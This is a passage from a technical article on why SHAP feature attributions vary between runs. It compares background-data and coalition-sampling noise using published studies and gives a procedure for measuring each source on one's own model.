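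A relative measure can avoid the problem of a fixed scale. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (2025) uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and a measure of rank agreement. A standard deviation of 0.01 is then large for a feature with a mean attribution of 0.02 and small for one with a mean of 0.3. The coefficient becomes erratic when the mean is near zero, so it should be used only for features whose mean attribution is above a minimum size.

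Confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) generally had more stable explanations than predictions between 0.4 and 0.6, but on Give Me Some Credit their explanations were sometimes less stable. Hwang and colleagues suggest this happens because the attributions for confident predictions are small and close together, so modest changes reorder them.

### How background rows cause the disagreement

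Exact Shapley values are averages over the background rows. When the fit includes all coalitions, randomly drawn rows therefore give the right answer on average, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of rows. The variance is zero when every run uses all the training rows, and on Diabetes, disagreement between runs rounded to zero with all 313 rows.

On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 random rows lowered the share of run pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. The typical change in an attribution should have fallen by a factor of four. The share fell by less, probably because it levels off when noise is large enough to reorder many features.

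Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the same effect on intensive-care records in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*. They explained a neural network's predictions of patient mortality with DeepExplainer, a SHAP method for neural networks that does not sample coalitions. For each background size, they drew 100 background sets. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance for every variable by a factor of 5 to 23, typically about 13, compared with the expected 10. The ranking of variables over all patients was most stable at the top and bottom and least stable in the middle.

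Choosing background rows more carefully can reduce how many are needed. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) proposes the compressed background data that Hwang and colleagues tested. Its method, "compress then explain" (CTE), uses the kernel thinning algorithm to pick a small set of rows whose distribution is close to that of the full data. On Give Me Some Credit, CTE lowered KernelSHAP's average error by 39% compared with random rows. Random sampling would need about 2.7 times as many rows to reach the same error.

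Hwang and colleagues found a smaller benefit between runs. CTE reduced the share of run pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit, but the share rose slightly on German Credit and Diabetes. Each sample already includes 100 of the only 313 or 790 training rows in those two datasets, so compression has less to improve. Baniecki and colleagues excluded datasets with fewer than 1,000 validation rows from their main comparison for a similar reason.

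Changing the definition of v does not remove the instability either. On Diabetes, Hwang and colleagues also estimated conditional Shapley values, which account for dependence between features. The estimator's own random draws still changed the leading feature in 5% to 6% of run pairs, compared with 7% to 9% for the usual definition with 100 random rows.

### Stable K-means explanations of a different game

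Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background with k-means makes reruns very similar, but the explanations were further from those computed with all training rows than when the background was a set of random rows. On Give Me Some Credit, the average Euclidean distance was 0.026 to 0.051, three to eight times the distance with random rows.

The results for the decision tree are the clearest, because some of the neural networks gave different outputs in the sampled and full-background runs. For the tree, the top three features differed from those in the full-background explanation in 89% of explanations with K-means, 16% with CTE and 6% with random rows.

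The model's output at a cluster centre need not equal its average output over the cluster. In the four-player game, where the model is 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1, 1, 1), take three background rows:

| Background | Shapley values |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0, 0) |
| All three rows | (3.33, 2, 0, 0) |
| One K-means centre, rounded | (4, 2, 0, 0) |

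The centre of the three rows is (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0). Rounding each coordinate to the nearest value in the data, as the K-means procedure in the study does, gives a row of zeros. Every run then returns (4, 2, 0, 0). A tool that draws one random row returns explanations that vary from run to run, but their average is correct.

Hwang and colleagues point out that the compressed background defines a different target. The values (4, 2, 0, 0) are exact for a comparison between the input and a row of zeros, and biased only if the reader wants a comparison with the whole population. Sampling more coalitions would not reduce that bias.

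### German Credit and a dataset with 278 features

German Credit is the only main dataset where both sources are active. Under the SHAP library's rule, a budget of 1,024 coalitions for 16 features would include all 272 coalitions of sizes 1, 2, 14 and 15 in every run. The other 752 would be drawn at random and would carry about half of the kernel weight.

The runs with all 790 training rows as background give the best estimate of the coalition noise, since only their coalitions can differ. For the two kinds of neural network, 9% to 13% of pairs in these runs still had different top-three sets. With 100 random background rows, the share for FT-Transformer was 28%. If these shares grow in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise, coalition sampling caused only about a tenth to a fifth of the variance at 100 rows. This estimate is rough, but background rows seem to be the larger source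 of noise here too.

Hwang and colleagues do not make this split themselves. They warn that the coalition seed does not control all of KernelSHAP's internal randomness when it samples coalitions, so the runs with 100 rows mix the two sources.

The study's opening example, from German Credit, is an extreme case. The model gives one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five runs had the same top three features. The number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh, with attributions between 0.004 and 0.084. Five rankings from the Mallows reference would disagree this much with a probability of only 0.002, compared with 0.68 for the median applicant. The median applicant also has three features that stay in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

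In an appendix, Hwang and colleagues explain predictions on Arrhythmia, a heart-disease dataset with 278 features, using 1,024 coalitions and the SHAP library's limit of ten non-zero features. Under the library's rule, this budget is too small to enumerate even the single-feature coalitions, so every coalition would be sampled at random. Between 34% and 38% of pairs of runs had different top features, and 78% to 84% had different top-three sets. The ten-feature lists from two runs had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.35, or roughly five features in common.

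Coalition sampling, the Lasso selection and the background rows all contribute to these figures, and the experiment does not separate their effects. There are fewer than four coalitions per feature here, so sampling noise from the coalitions probably matters much more than on German Credit.

### Reruns with a fixed background

Only a few recent studies hold the background fixed. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several explainers 50 times on each of 50 rows from four datasets, giving SHAP and LIME the same background data and number of samples. On their Churn and Diabetes data, SHAP's attributions were almost identical in every run. This would hardly be possible if each run drew new background rows, since the 30% that Hwang and colleagues reported on Diabetes shows how much new rows can change the results. SHAP's runs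 differed on Heart Disease and Mobile, which have 13 and 20 features in their standard versions, as expected when the default budget no longer covers every coalition.

Conti and colleagues judge a ranking by how well the distributions of the estimates for neighbouring features separate over repeated runs. They call an explanation k-stable if its top k features are separated by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two normally distributed estimates with equal spread reach this threshold when their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Like the other measures of stability, k-stability does not show whether the ranking is right.

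Kelodjou and colleagues attributed most of the instability in their reruns on the dry bean data to the way KernelSHAP generates coalitions. This is compatible with Hwang and colleagues' results, because the dry bean reruns used identical parameters and a budget far below the number of possible coalitions.

The sources of instability are harder to separate when a tool estimates each v(S) from its own small sample. The experiments in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) used ten samples per coalition, so each new coalition also added new noise from sampling the missing features.

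### How to separate the sources on your own model

The following procedure splits the variance for one prediction with a fixed model. It takes 25 explanations.

1. Compare the budget with 2ⁿ − 2. If the budget is at least that large, there is no coalition noise and only the background needs testing. Turn off feature selection, or set it to keep all n features.
2. Check the seeds. Run the explainer twice with the same background and the same seed, and make sure the results are identical. With the SHAP library, reset NumPy's global seed before each call.
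3. Draw five background sets of the usual size from the training data and save them.
4. Explain the prediction five times with each saved set, using a new coalition seed each time.
5. For each feature, compute the two variances:

coalition variance = average, over the five sets, of the variance among runs with the same set

background variance = variance of the five set averages − coalition variance / 5

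6. Run the explainer once with a much larger background, ideally all the training rows. If the average of the 25 runs is far from this result compared with their spread, the usual background is biased.

The subtraction in step 5 is needed because averaging over five runs still leaves a fifth of the coalition variance. Step 6 matters most for K-means, whose background variance can be close to zero while its bias is large.

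Checking the seed is worthwhile because a bug in the R package *kernelshap* left the random choice of background rows outside the user's seed until ModelOriented fixed it in September 2025. For parallel runs, Seldon's *shap wrappers* include a class that sets KernelSHAP's seed when a separate process creates the explainer.

Suppose that for one feature, runs with the same background set have a standard deviation of 0.010, and the averages of the five sets have a standard deviation of 0.021. The coalition variance is 0.000100. The background variance is 0.000441 − 0.000020 = 0.000421, where the subtracted term is the coalition variance remaining in the set averages. Coalition sampling therefore accounts for 19% of the total variance. Doubling the number of coalitions would lower the total by about 10%, while doubling the number of background rows would lower it by about 40%. Both changes double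 the number of model predictions.

For a given number of predictions, the total variance is lowest when the two parts are equal, provided each is inversely proportional to its own sample size. In the example, using about twice as many background rows and half as many coalitions would reduce the variance by 21% with the same number of predictions. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) applies a similar test to games with random values, changing one sample size at a time. The number of sampled games mattered more than the number of joining orders, much as background rows matter more than coalitions in the example.

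Estimates from five runs are rough, because a standard deviation calculated from five normally distributed values is typically off by about a third. Conti and colleagues found that their separation scores changed little with the number of runs, except that five runs made the features of the Mobile data look better separated than they were. Ten background sets give a more reliable split, if the model is fast enough to make that many practical.

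The total standard deviation also shows which parts of the ranking to trust. In the example it is √0.000521, or about 0.023. By Conti and colleagues' criterion, two features with this much noise need to differ by about 0.06 before their order is reliable.
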